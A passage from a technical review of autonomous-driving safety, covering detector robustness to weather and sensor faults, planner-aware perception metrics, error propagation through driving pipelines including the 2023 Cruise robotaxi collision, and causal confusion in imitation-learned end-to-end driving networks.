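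The test was easier than real weather. It deleted points at random, which thins out near and far objects alike, whereas fog removes distant points first and adds false ones. It also never degraded both sensors at once, as heavy rain would.

*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on nuScenes data with 27 simulated corruptions, each at five strengths. The results for two older detectors show how fragile detection with a single type of sensor can be. BEVFormer, a camera-only detector from 2022, fell from a mean average precision (mAP) of 41.7% to 5.7% in simulated snow. CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector from 2021, handled snow well but fell from 59.3% to 43.8% in fog. RoboDistill, the paper's own camera-lidar detector, scored 70.5% on clean data and at least 68.0% in snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight.

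This result probably overstates how well RoboDistill would perform in real weather, because Song and colleagues pretrained its image network on the same types of corruption they used in the test. On a related benchmark, its AP for cars in simulated rain was 86.8% with this pretraining and 56.8% without it. The benchmark's five strengths also don't correspond to measured snowfall or visibility, so nobody can derive an operating limit from them.

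RoboDistill lost more accuracy from sensor problems than from weather. Its mAP fell to 59.9% when camera and lidar data were out of sync, and to 47.3% when the lidar lost part of its field of view. A lidar-only version also scored 47.3% in the second test, so adding cameras did not make up for the loss. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports the same dependence on lidar in all the fused detectors it compares.

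### When the sensors fail together

Sensor fusion works best when a problem affects only one sensor. Low sun can blind a camera while radar still measures distance and speed. A camera can distinguish a pedestrian from a post, and lidar can then locate the pedestrian precisely.

The rule for combining sensors determines which errors remain. If one sensor is enough to register an object, the system misses fewer objects, but every sensor's false detections reach the planner. If the sensors have to agree, the system discards false detections but also real objects that only one sensor can detect. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a simulated collision caused by such a rule in Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Openpilot ignored any vehicle ahead if the camera's confidence was below 50%. The radar had located the vehicle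 correctly, but the camera's confidence was 49.9%, and the car crashed.

Sensors can also fail together because of a shared cause, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose the cameras and the lidar each miss 2% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss only 0.04% of pedestrians. But if 0.5% of pedestrians are behind a van or in dense fog where neither sensor can detect them, both miss at least 0.5%, more than twelve times as many. Radar may help in fog, but another sensor on the same roof will usually have the same blind spot behind the van.

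Possenti and colleagues also expect redundancy to fail in less visible ways, though they did not measure any detector's performance. If a knock turns the lidar by one degree, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears almost a metre to the side. Each sensor still seems to work normally, and only a comparison between sensors reveals the fault. Delays cause similar errors, since a car at 50 km/h moves 11 metres in 0.8 seconds. Faults can also combine, as when moisture enters a cracked lens and causes distortion that resembles ordinary visual clutter.

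Adding a second neural network may not prevent detection errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that developers can't assume separate networks make independent errors, even when the networks use different data. The finding does not directly cover sensors as different as cameras and radar. But if none of the training data includes a ladder in the road, the networks for both sensors may miss it. An attacker can also target several sensors.

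### Which errors matter to the planner

Average precision (AP) is a poor measure of safety because it ignores where an error happens. If two detectors each miss five of the same 100 pedestrians, both have a recall of 95% and their AP could be identical, even if one misses five people behind a fence 60 metres away and the other misses five people in the car's lane.

Oboril and colleagues call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision about whether the situation is safe. For a car following another, an error is dangerous when

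perceived distance > required distance > real distance

If the required distance is 40 metres, misreading 35 metres as 45 makes an unsafe gap look safe. Misreading 100 metres as 120 is a larger error, but the gap is safe either way.

Several metrics build on this idea. Planning-aware Average Precision, from *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), scores only visible objects that have a significant effect on the car's motion. It also compares the corners of an object's box rather than its centre, because a box with the right centre can still stick out into the car's path if its angle is wrong.

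*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) keeps all the objects but weights them differently. The weight depends on the gradient ∂c/∂s, where c is the planner's cost and s is another road user's position. This gradient measures how strongly a small change in s would change the cost. In one head-on scene, two forecasts of an oncoming vehicle have the same displacement error, but the forecast that veers into the autonomous car's path gets a much higher weight than the one that veers away.

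*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) evaluates perception errors by their effect on the planner's choice between actions. The planner gives each action a utility and picks the action with the highest, so an error is harmless if it leaves the comparison between actions unchanged. Suppose a pedestrian is ahead, and braking has a utility of −1 while driving on has −100. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the utility of driving on may rise to 0, and the planner would drive on. Failing to detect a parked car behind the vehicle might lower both utilities equally and leave the choice the same.

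People seem to find it sensible to evaluate detectors by how the planner responds to their output. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) asked crowdworkers to judge different detection outputs for the same scene. Their judgments matched a metric based on the planner's response significantly more often than they matched standard metrics.

The weakness of these metrics is that they depend on the planner. If a planner wrongly ignores pedestrians at the kerb, the metric will count failures to detect them as harmless, and a detector that passed with one planner may be unsafe with another. Simple rules, such as giving more weight to errors directly ahead, avoid this dependence but are cruder. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points to a more direct method, inserting errors into a closed-loop simulation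 and counting how many lead to danger, although the result also holds only for the planner in the simulation.

### The same errors inside an end-to-end network

An end-to-end network can miss a pedestrian because of foggy lidar data or dirty camera images, just as a modular system can. But it may have no object list to check, in which case a missed detection looks the same from outside as a planning mistake, and a false detection appears only as braking for no visible reason.

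End-to-end networks may handle weak evidence better than a modular system. In a modular system, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 removes an object that scores 0.49, so the planner never receives it. In an end-to-end network, the same faint evidence can still slow the car a little. But the network has no threshold that an engineer can adjust or score that a monitor can check.

Some designs restore part of the missing object list. Networks such as UniAD produce occupancy maps, and Wang and colleagues also point to interpretable cost maps, which assign a cost to each place the car could drive. If the network chooses its trajectory from that map, a low cost where a pedestrian is standing reveals an error. A VLA can also describe objects in words, though it may name some that aren't there.

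Without such outputs, engineers can run the network on a clean recording x and a corrupted copy x′, then measure how far apart the two trajectories are:

Δ = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

This test needs no object list, and dirt that hides only a parked car behind the vehicle has little effect on the result. But a small Δ can also mean that the network missed a pedestrian even in the clean recording. Engineers therefore need scenes in which the car brakes correctly on clean data, so that they can attribute a failure to brake on the corrupted copy to the corruption.

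## Errors in prediction, planning and control, and how they spread between modules

A self-driving car can crash even when it detects the objects around it correctly. Later modules must still forecast how other road users will move, choose a path, and steer and brake along it, and each must finish in time. Errors also spread, because each module works from the output of the one before it.

### Failures with a correct object list

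Prediction software usually computes several possible futures for each road user. Suppose it gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 70% chance of waiting and a 30% chance of stepping out. If she steps out, the forecast may still have been sound. To find out whether 30% was too low, engineers need to check how often pedestrians step out in many similar scenes. If the forecast had not included a crossing at all, they could find that error in a single log.

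A planner can also choose a dangerous path when its forecasts are correct. Many planners assign a penalty to each candidate path and pick the path with the lowest. Suppose braking carries a penalty of 5 points for delay and discomfort, a collision carries 1,000, and driving on has a 0.3% risk of collision. The expected penalty for driving on is 0.003 × 1,000 = 3, so the planner drives on. If the collision penalty were 10,000, the expected penalty would be 30 and the planner would brake. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the fault is in the weights. Uber's engineers also designed in a planning failure in the Tempe case by suppressing emergency braking.

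The opposite failure is a planner that freezes because no path looks safe. If a cyclist might drift sideways at up to 1 m/s in either direction, after two seconds she could be anywhere in a band 4 metres wide, which is wider than a typical lane. With several road users, these bands can cover the whole street. Human drivers get through because other people make room for them, but a planner can't account for this if it assumes that its own actions don't affect how others move. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated Cruise robotaxis for needlessly hard braking and for becoming immobilised, and concluded that either can raise the risk of a crash.

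A path can also be clear of obstacles and still be impossible to drive. Following a bend of radius r at speed v requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 50 km/h and a radius of 25 metres, this is 7.7 m/s², which good tyres can just about provide on dry asphalt. On a wet road the limit might be only 5 m/s², so the car would slide wide, perhaps into oncoming traffic. This is a planning failure, because the path required more grip than was available. If the path was feasible but the car left it, for example because the controller corrected the steering too slowly, it is a control failure.

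### Half a second at 20 metres per second

A correct plan is dangerous if it arrives too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead when the camera takes an image. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 33 metres to stop. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to start braking, the car stops almost 5 metres short of the pedestrian. If it takes half a second, the car covers 10 metres before braking and hits her at 23 km/h. The planned trajectory could be identical in both cases, and an open-loop test that only compares positions would give both the same score.

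Delay also makes the input out of date. If the automated vehicle and an oncoming car are both travelling at 20 m/s, they will be 20 metres closer after half a second, so a left turn that was safe when the camera took the image may no longer be safe.

A VLA's inference time depends partly on how much text the model generates. NVIDIA measured 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1, during which a car at 20 m/s travels about 2 metres. The first of the 64 points in the planned trajectory is due after 0.1 seconds, just as the output arrives. If the delay were half a second, the times for the first five points would already have passed.

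The VLA model generates its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At an assumed 2 milliseconds per token, 40 tokens take 80 milliseconds and 200 take 400. If a model generates more text in confusing scenes, its delay will be longest when the car has the least time to react, and an average inference time will not show this. Developers can cap the length of the text, but a cap may cut the reasoning short. They can also let a faster planner drive while the VLA is still generating text, but the VLA's output may reach that planner after the scene has changed.

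### How a small error spreads

Information that has no field in the interface between two modules is lost, as happened with the feet under the van in the pedestrian scene. A detector may have only a rough estimate of a cyclist's heading but pass it on as a single number, without the uncertainty. A prediction module may send only the most likely future, so when a pedestrian has a 30% chance of stepping out, the planner receives only the prediction that the pedestrian will wait. The interface may also leave out history, such as four changes to an object's label in the last three seconds. The next module then treats its input as true because it has no other information.

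Suppose a cyclist riding at 6 m/s starts to move out around a parked car. The detector finds her, but its box is rotated by 5 degrees, so she seems to be riding parallel to the kerb. Most benchmarks would accept this detection. The prediction module extends her path by three seconds, or 18 metres, which puts the forecast 1.6 metres to the side of where she will be. The planner has to leave 1.5 metres of clearance, and it leaves that much from her forecast position. The controller follows the planned path exactly, and the car hits her.

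Each module's error stayed within a tolerance its developers might accept, so every module could pass when tested separately. New frames arrive several times a second and would soon correct a random error. The error becomes dangerous when it has a lasting cause, such as a child trailer that distorts the bounding box in every frame.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) describes how early perception faults, including calibration shifts and misclassified objects, spread through the rest of the pipeline. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues injected camera and lidar faults into Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and searched for those that led to safety violations. They then checked their findings on a real Apollo vehicle.

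A common way to estimate the combined risk is to multiply the reliabilities of the stages. If perception, prediction and planning succeed in 99%, 98% and 99% of difficult scenes, and their failures are independent, all three succeed in

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96

or 96% of scenes. The failures are unlikely to be independent, because a dark, crowded street makes both detection and prediction harder. But with these three figures, dependence changes the result very little. If the failures never coincide, they add up to 4% of scenes, and if they coincide as often as possible, to 2%. The true figure must therefore lie between 96% and 98%.

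The bigger problem is that the three figures may not hold once the modules are connected. Researchers often test prediction on cleaned-up recordings, where every road user has a smooth and complete track. If prediction's reliability fell from 98% to 93% with the tracks that a real detector produces, the chain would succeed in only 91% of scenes. A later module can also make up for an earlier module's error. In the cyclist example, a planner that always leaves 3 metres of clearance would do this. Testing each module separately can't measure either effect, so developers have to test the whole chain.

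### Tracing failures through Autoware

Engineers can also trace errors within perception by replacing a module's output with the correct one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues automated this search for Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (2025). They divided Autoware's camera-lidar perception into ten modules.

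Their program compares each module's output with the real objects and flags modules that miss, misclassify or misplace objects, or report ones that don't exist. Many flagged modules have only passed on an earlier error, so the program has to separate them from the modules where the errors began. It starts where two branches of the software merge, for example where the results of two lidar detectors are combined. It corrects the output of one branch and reruns the scene. If the merged result is still wrong, it drops that branch from the search; if the result is now right, it drops the other. Within the remaining branch, it corrects the first half of the modules, checks whether the failure persists, and repeats this with smaller and smaller groups.

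The researchers tested the program in simulation on seven groups of real faults that developers had reported on Autoware's public issue tracker. It identified the responsible modules with an average F1 score of 95%, compared with 75% for the best of three existing methods. It needed about three reruns per failure and less than five minutes.

The 95% score counts any one valid explanation as fully correct. Often several branches miss the same object, and repairing any one of them would be enough. When Wang and colleagues scored the program against all the responsible modules in the camera-lidar pipeline, its F1 score fell from 97% to 78%. The higher figure is a reliable guide to whether the program can find one repair that works, but not to whether it can find everything that went wrong. All seven groups ended in a missed object, so the evidence on false and misclassified objects comes mainly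 from faults the researchers injected. In a smaller check on Apollo, with six real and four injected faults, the program found every faulty module.

Some cases show that a protective step can cause a failure. Autoware's validation module, which removes false objects, also removed traffic cones that a lidar detector had found correctly. Another module's maximum size for trucks was too low, which contributed to the system missing a truck directly ahead.

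In another case, the car stopped at the foot of a ramp and stayed there, even after the object recognition was corrected. The interface was passing too much data to the planner, which received the unfiltered lidar points as well as the finished object list. The planner treated the points from the rising road as an obstacle.

A simulator automatically supplies the correct outputs that the method substitutes, but after a real crash someone has to reconstruct them from recordings. The method also assumes that each fault along a path would be enough to cause the failure by itself. Wang and colleagues found no Autoware cases in which faults had to combine, but the Cruise collision of October 2023 seems to have required a combination of faults.

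### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, then drove on with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes on Cruise's behalf, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the analysis's scattered timelines and criticised some of its conclusions. He advises readers to assume that the published material presents Cruise as favourably as possible.

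The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would clear its lane in time, and the car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was still in the lane. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that speeding up towards her left less time to react to surprises and conflicted with a California rule that requires drivers to slow down.

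She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi had forecasts for her and the Nissan, and the two predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the planner only checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The software dropped her track about a second later and afterwards detected her only intermittently.

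The Nissan threw the pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane when the robotaxi was 6.5 metres and 0.78 seconds from hitting her. According to Exponent, braking at that moment would have narrowly avoided contact. The robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second later, after covering more than 4 metres, and hit her at 30 km/h. A detection of "occupied space", rather than a tracked pedestrian, triggered the braking.

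Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, since the system could have reacted to that impact up to two seconds before the last moment to brake in time. Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing. It assumed that a driver at night needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard, plus more than a second to brake. On that assumption, most drivers would also have hit her.

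After the impact, the robotaxi's errors built on one another:

| Step | What the system worked from | What was true | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A track that placed the pedestrian beside the car | She was in front of it | The collision software received a wrong position |
| Impact type | A side collision | A frontal collision, after which a wheel ran over her | The system chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop |
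| Stopping place | A map with a mislabelled lane edge | The car was already in the outermost lane | The system rejected its position and moved on |

The tracking error occurred because the car's lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg just before impact, while the rest of her body was hidden from them, according to a passage of the Exponent report quoted in The Autopian. Switching between labels had disrupted the forecasts in Tempe, but the uncertain label was not to blame here; the Cruise software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian when it decided what to do after a collision.

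The robotaxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and dragged the pedestrian 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. A wheel slipped against her body, and the mismatch between wheel speeds eventually put the system into a degraded mode that stopped the car. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

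Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side of the car, because a stationary car in traffic can cause another crash. The industry calls this kind of stable, stopped state a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman points out that the definition doesn't require the risk to be minimal. The manoeuvre was dangerous here because it was safe only if the space under and in front of the car was empty, and the system had no reliable way to check. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

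According to Exponent, the root cause of the movement was that the system misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the map error was a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have prevented the movement. The system would have made an emergency stop if it had identified the impact type correctly, and with a correct map it would probably have accepted the place where it had already stopped. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so both errors are functional insufficiencies in the sense of ISO 21448. Cruise recalled its software in November 2023, and NHTSA describes the defect as a collision response that could make the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

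### Remedies and their limits

Modules lose less information if their interfaces carry probabilities and alternatives. A planner that receives the 30% chance of a crossing can slow down early with little disruption. After the Cruise software lost track of the pedestrian, it could have kept an estimate of where she might be, which would probably have included the road just ahead of the car. But probabilities only help if they are accurate, and software can't assign one to a person it never detected. Wider ranges of possible positions also make a planner more likely to freeze.

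Wang and colleagues, in their survey of driving safety, discuss sensor redundancy and formal verification as ways to limit the spread of errors. Redundancy partly worked for Cruise, since the check for occupied space triggered braking when pedestrian tracking had failed. But the braking came too late to prevent the impact, and the check didn't correct the track that the collision software used. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software always has a stated property, such as never planning a path through a listed object, but that proof doesn't cover objects missing from the list.

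Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017, can act as a separate check on a planner. For a car following another, it requires a distance of at least

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

where v is the speed of the following car, u the speed of the car ahead and ρ the response time. The following car may accelerate at up to a during the response time and then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², the required distance is 22 metres. Cutting the response time to 0.1 seconds halves it to 11 metres, so a slow model has to keep a longer gap.

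The rule depends on accurate inputs. If the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s but perception reports 20, the check approves a gap 11 metres shorter than the correct distance of 33 metres. On a wet road where the following car can brake at only 4 m/s², the required distance rises to about 40 metres. Developers can choose cautious values for every condition, but other drivers will then keep cutting into the gap, and the car will keep slowing down to restore it.

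RSS also relies on assumptions about how road users can reasonably be expected to move, which help little when a pedestrian is thrown from the next lane. After the impact, no distance rule could have protected her, because the system's estimate of her position was wrong.

Koopman proposes a precaution that would not have depended on a correct position. After detecting a collision, the car should wait briefly for a remote operator before moving again, and it should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath it. This requires a working connection and an operator with a good enough view. The car also blocks traffic while it waits, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards moving its cars too soon.

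## Causal confusion in end-to-end driving

An end-to-end network can detect a pedestrian correctly and still fail to brake, because it has learned to brake for something else. Imitation learning rewards the network only for matching the human driver's actions, so it may come to rely on any cue that nearly always accompanies braking in the recordings. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a learned policy (the rule that turns inputs into actions) relies on something that accompanies the right action in the training data but does not cause it. Under ISO 21448, this is a functional insufficiency, and the triggering condition is any scene in which the cue or the real cause appears without the other.

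### The brake light on the dashboard

The standard example is a thought experiment by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). A network learns to drive from recorded images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recordings well because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it never starts braking.

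A small causal graph shows why the recordings mislead the network. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

pedestrian ahead (earlier) → braking (earlier) → light on (now)

pedestrian ahead (earlier) → pedestrian ahead (now) → braking (now)

The brake indicator light and the driver's current braking are correlated because the pedestrian leads to both, but the light does not cause the braking. Intervening on the light would show this. Suppose the driver brakes in 95% of frames with the light on, so P(brake | light on) = 0.95. If the light were rewired to come on at random, the driver might brake in only 10% of frames with the light on, the same share as in frames with it off, so P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.10. A network that learns only from recordings fits the first probability, although safe driving depends on the second.

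De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill, controlling a one-legged robot and playing three Atari games. For each task, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. But the network that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform the task as well as the other or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

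De Haan and colleagues take their driving evidence from an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when the networks drove, the one with past positions covered little more than half the distance the other did and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence of causal confusion. That may overstate the evidence, since the collision counts varied widely and nobody checked which inputs the network relied on, but causal confusion would produce this pattern.

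Their remedy searches for the inputs that matter. They write the choice of inputs as a list G of zeros and ones, one for each input, and train a single network

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where X is the list of inputs and multiplying by G sets the excluded ones to zero. Because G changes at random during training, the network learns to act with any subset. The researchers then let it act in the environment with different subsets, record the total reward of each attempt, and use linear regression to estimate how much each input helps. Thirty inputs allow about a billion subsets, so trying them all would be impossible. On the hill and robot tasks, the method found the true causes after tens of attempts.

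This would be hard to repeat in a car. Some of the policies tried will crash, so the trials need a simulator. The method also needs inputs that each describe one thing, but a camera image mixes the pedestrian and the dashboard light in one grid of pixels. For the games, a second network compressed each image into 30 or 50 separate numbers, and this step alone made the policies somewhat worse.

### Copying the last action

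*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats what it calls the copycat problem as an especially common form of causal confusion. The misleading cue is the previous action, which a driving network can infer from the car's speed or two successive images, even without a dashboard light.

Suppose a driving dataset has two frames per second, each labeled "go" or "stop", and 97% of the labels match the previous frame's. The label then changes about every 17 seconds, which is plausible for city traffic. A policy that ignores the road and repeats the previous frame's label scores 97%, higher than a policy that responds to the road and is right in 95% of frames, even if the second policy gets most of the changes right.

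The copying policy gets all 300 changes wrong, including every moment when the driver began to brake. When it drives by itself, the last action it copies is its own, so it stays stopped forever if it starts from a stop and never brakes if it starts while moving. Real networks also respond to the road, so they fail less completely, but the training score penalizes copying very little.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found this failure in CARLA, a driving simulator, and called it the inertia problem. Their network received a camera image, a route command and the car's speed. In the training recordings, a car that is stationary, for instance at a red light, almost always stays stationary in the next frame. The network learned to associate low speed with no acceleration, so it stopped too often and had trouble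 setting off again. The researchers counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before the time limit.

More training data made the inertia problem worse. In an unfamiliar town with new weather and no other vehicles or pedestrians to wait for, the network trained on 10 hours of data reached its destination in 91% of episodes and ran out of time in 4%. The network trained on 100 hours succeeded in 55% and ran out of time in 42%. Some of these timeouts may have had other causes, and in the same town with familiar weather the 100-hour network did slightly better than the 10-hour one. But the count of inertia failures also rose with the amount of data. Extra hours of ordinary driving contain many more frames of waiting than of setting off.

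A modular planner with a written rule for green lights would not learn this association. But Codevilla and colleagues point out that such a planner can still fail if perception misses the light or the rules omit a relevant obstacle.

### Planning with the cameras switched off

A network can also get good open-loop scores from the car's own speed and recent path, with little use of the cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on nuScenes by comparing Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end networks that use cameras. Ego-MLP is a small network that receives only the car's speed, acceleration, heading angle and route command. The table shows averages over plans of one, two and three seconds.

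| Planner | Distance from the recorded path (m) | Collision rate (%) | Plans that hit the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |

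A network that receives no images matched the best camera-based planners on the two standard measures. One reason is that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and continuing as before is usually right in those cases. Li and colleagues added a third measure, which tests whether the planned path stays on the road. It separates the planners better because following a curve requires information about the road.

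When given blank images, VAD detected nothing, but its planned paths moved only 9 centimetres further from the recorded paths on average. Li and colleagues describe the effect on planning as small. But the collision rate rose by more than 60% in relative terms, so the cameras did contribute to planning, probably in the minority of scenes where the driver had to react.

They also consider it a serious safety risk that VAD's plans changed drastically when they altered the speed input. This evidence is weaker because a car's speed determines where it can be in three seconds, so a sound planner would also plan a much shorter path if someone halved its speed reading. Relying on speed becomes causal confusion when the network uses it to decide whether to brake or set off, and a distance averaged over mostly straight driving can't distinguish this from legitimate use of speed.

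Newer benchmarks are designed to remove the shortcut. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes one of them, NAVSIM, which discards scenes that a constant-velocity plan nearly solves and scores plans with a short simulation instead of the distance measure. NAVSIM's creators report that own-motion data remain useful there, but that planners relying on those data alone no longer compete with sensor-based ones. The other road users in the simulation don't react to the car, and the simulation is too short for errors to build up much.

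### When the policy drives by itself

Data on a car's own motion can help or harm a planning network, depending on how the network learned. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop simulations of planners trained on nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of recorded driving. A transformer trained by imitation scored 61.3 out of 100 without own-motion data and 54.8 with it. A simpler network that learned by driving in the simulator improved from 78.8 to 90.4 when it received the same data. When the simpler network learned by imitation instead, own-motion data lowered its score by about a point, so the difference in design doesn't explain the reversal.

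Canevaro and colleagues suggest that causal confusion could explain these results, but they didn't test which cues each network used. Their planners received accurate maps and object positions instead of camera images, so the results may not carry over to a full end-to-end system.

Networks that use images can also drive worse despite good open-loop results. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts Openpilot, the driver-assistance software, to drive in scenes reconstructed from recordings. In one group of experiments, longer training on recordings gave the lowest open-loop error but the largest increase in scenes that scored zero because of something the car had caused. Removing a block of extra imitation data raised the mean score by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

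These failures can have causes other than copying. In 31 of 35 collisions, the car was ahead of the human driver's timing, typically by two seconds, which is the opposite of inertia. *Lao Siji* lists two of the system's speed rules as possible contributors.

Closed-loop scores can also hide a policy's weaknesses. Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark, includes a controller that turns planned paths into steering. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that this controller sometimes overrides the model's steering. Without the override, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8 and it completed no route successfully, while VAD's score barely changed. On the same small set of routes, a baseline that used no sensor input and followed the route at 5 m/s scored almost as well as the two networks with the override.

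### Four problems that look alike

Several other problems can produce the same crash as causal confusion, and they need different repairs.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Score on new recordings of human driving | When the policy drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | The policy relies on a cue that doesn't cause the right action | Usually good | Fails where the cue and the cause come apart |
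| Covariate shift | The policy's own actions lead to situations missing from the training data | Usually good | Gets worse as the car strays |
| Ordinary overfitting | The network has memorised details of its training examples | Bad | Bad |
| Detection error | The network doesn't register an object | Bad where that object matters | Fails where that object matters |

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) describes low open-loop error with poor closed-loop driving as the mark of causally confused policies. Covariate shift also produces this pattern. If a car drifts half a metre towards the kerb and the network has never received an image from that position, it may steer badly even if it relies on the lane markings, which are the right cue. To tell the two problems apart, an engineer can change only the suspected cue in a situation that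 is common in the recordings. A causally confused policy will fail there even though the car hasn't drifted.

The categories can overlap. In the inertia experiments, the 100-hour network still succeeded in 96% of episodes in its training town and weather, so its sharp drop in success elsewhere also looks like overfitting to the training conditions. Codevilla and colleagues give both explanations.

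A well-known mathematical result describes how fast errors can build up through covariate shift. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step when it receives the situations that the human driver met, and each mistake costs at most 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

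J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost over T steps. One factor of T appears because the first mistake can come at any step. The other appears because that mistake can take the car into unfamiliar situations, where every remaining step may also go wrong.

With ε = 0.001 and ten steps per second, a ten-second drive has T = 100. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Under the bound, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. Doubling the length of the drive raises the two figures to 0.2 and 40.

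The bound doesn't depend on why the policy fails in unfamiliar situations, so it can't identify causal confusion as the cause. But causal confusion can bring the policy's error close to the worst case. If a network with the inertia problem stops the car once by mistake, the car's zero speed makes the network more likely to keep it stopped at every later step.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that error grows at most linearly with T, rather than quadratically, if training uses a logarithmic loss, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, one policy serves for all time steps, and the network could in principle represent the expert's policy exactly. It is unclear how much of this guarantee applies to driving, because human drivers vary in how they act in the same situation and use information that the network may not receive, such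 as a glance from a pedestrian.

### Tests for a shortcut

The simplest way to test whether a driving network uses an input is to mask it. If the planned path stays the same when the camera images are blank, the network wasn't using the images in that scene. If the path changes, the network may only be reacting to blank images because it never saw any in training. Retraining without the input avoids this problem, but it produces a different network, which may have learned other shortcuts. It also requires several training runs, because the random seed can change how a network drives. Codevilla and colleagues trained two copies of a network that differed only in their seeds, and one hit other vehicles more often while the other tended to stop for no reason.

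Removing an object from a recording tests whether the network's response depends on that object. An engineer takes a recording in which the car brakes for a pedestrian, edits her out of the images and runs the network again. If it still brakes, the pedestrian wasn't necessary for the braking, although something else in the scene, such as a red light, could justify it equally well. If it no longer brakes, the braking depended on the pixels that changed. This doesn't show that the network would brake for another pedestrian, or for the same one against a different background. The edit must also remove her shadow and fill in the road convincingly, or the network may respond to what the edit left behind.

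The most direct test for copying is to change the history. The engineer keeps the current scene, say a stationary car at a light that has just turned green, and alters the speed input or the earlier frames. If the network drives off when the speed input is 5 m/s but not when it is zero, the zero reading is keeping the car stopped. Again, the altered input may be impossible, since the images still show a stationary car. The network should also respond to speed in many scenes, so the test proves a shortcut only where the right action is the same at both speeds.

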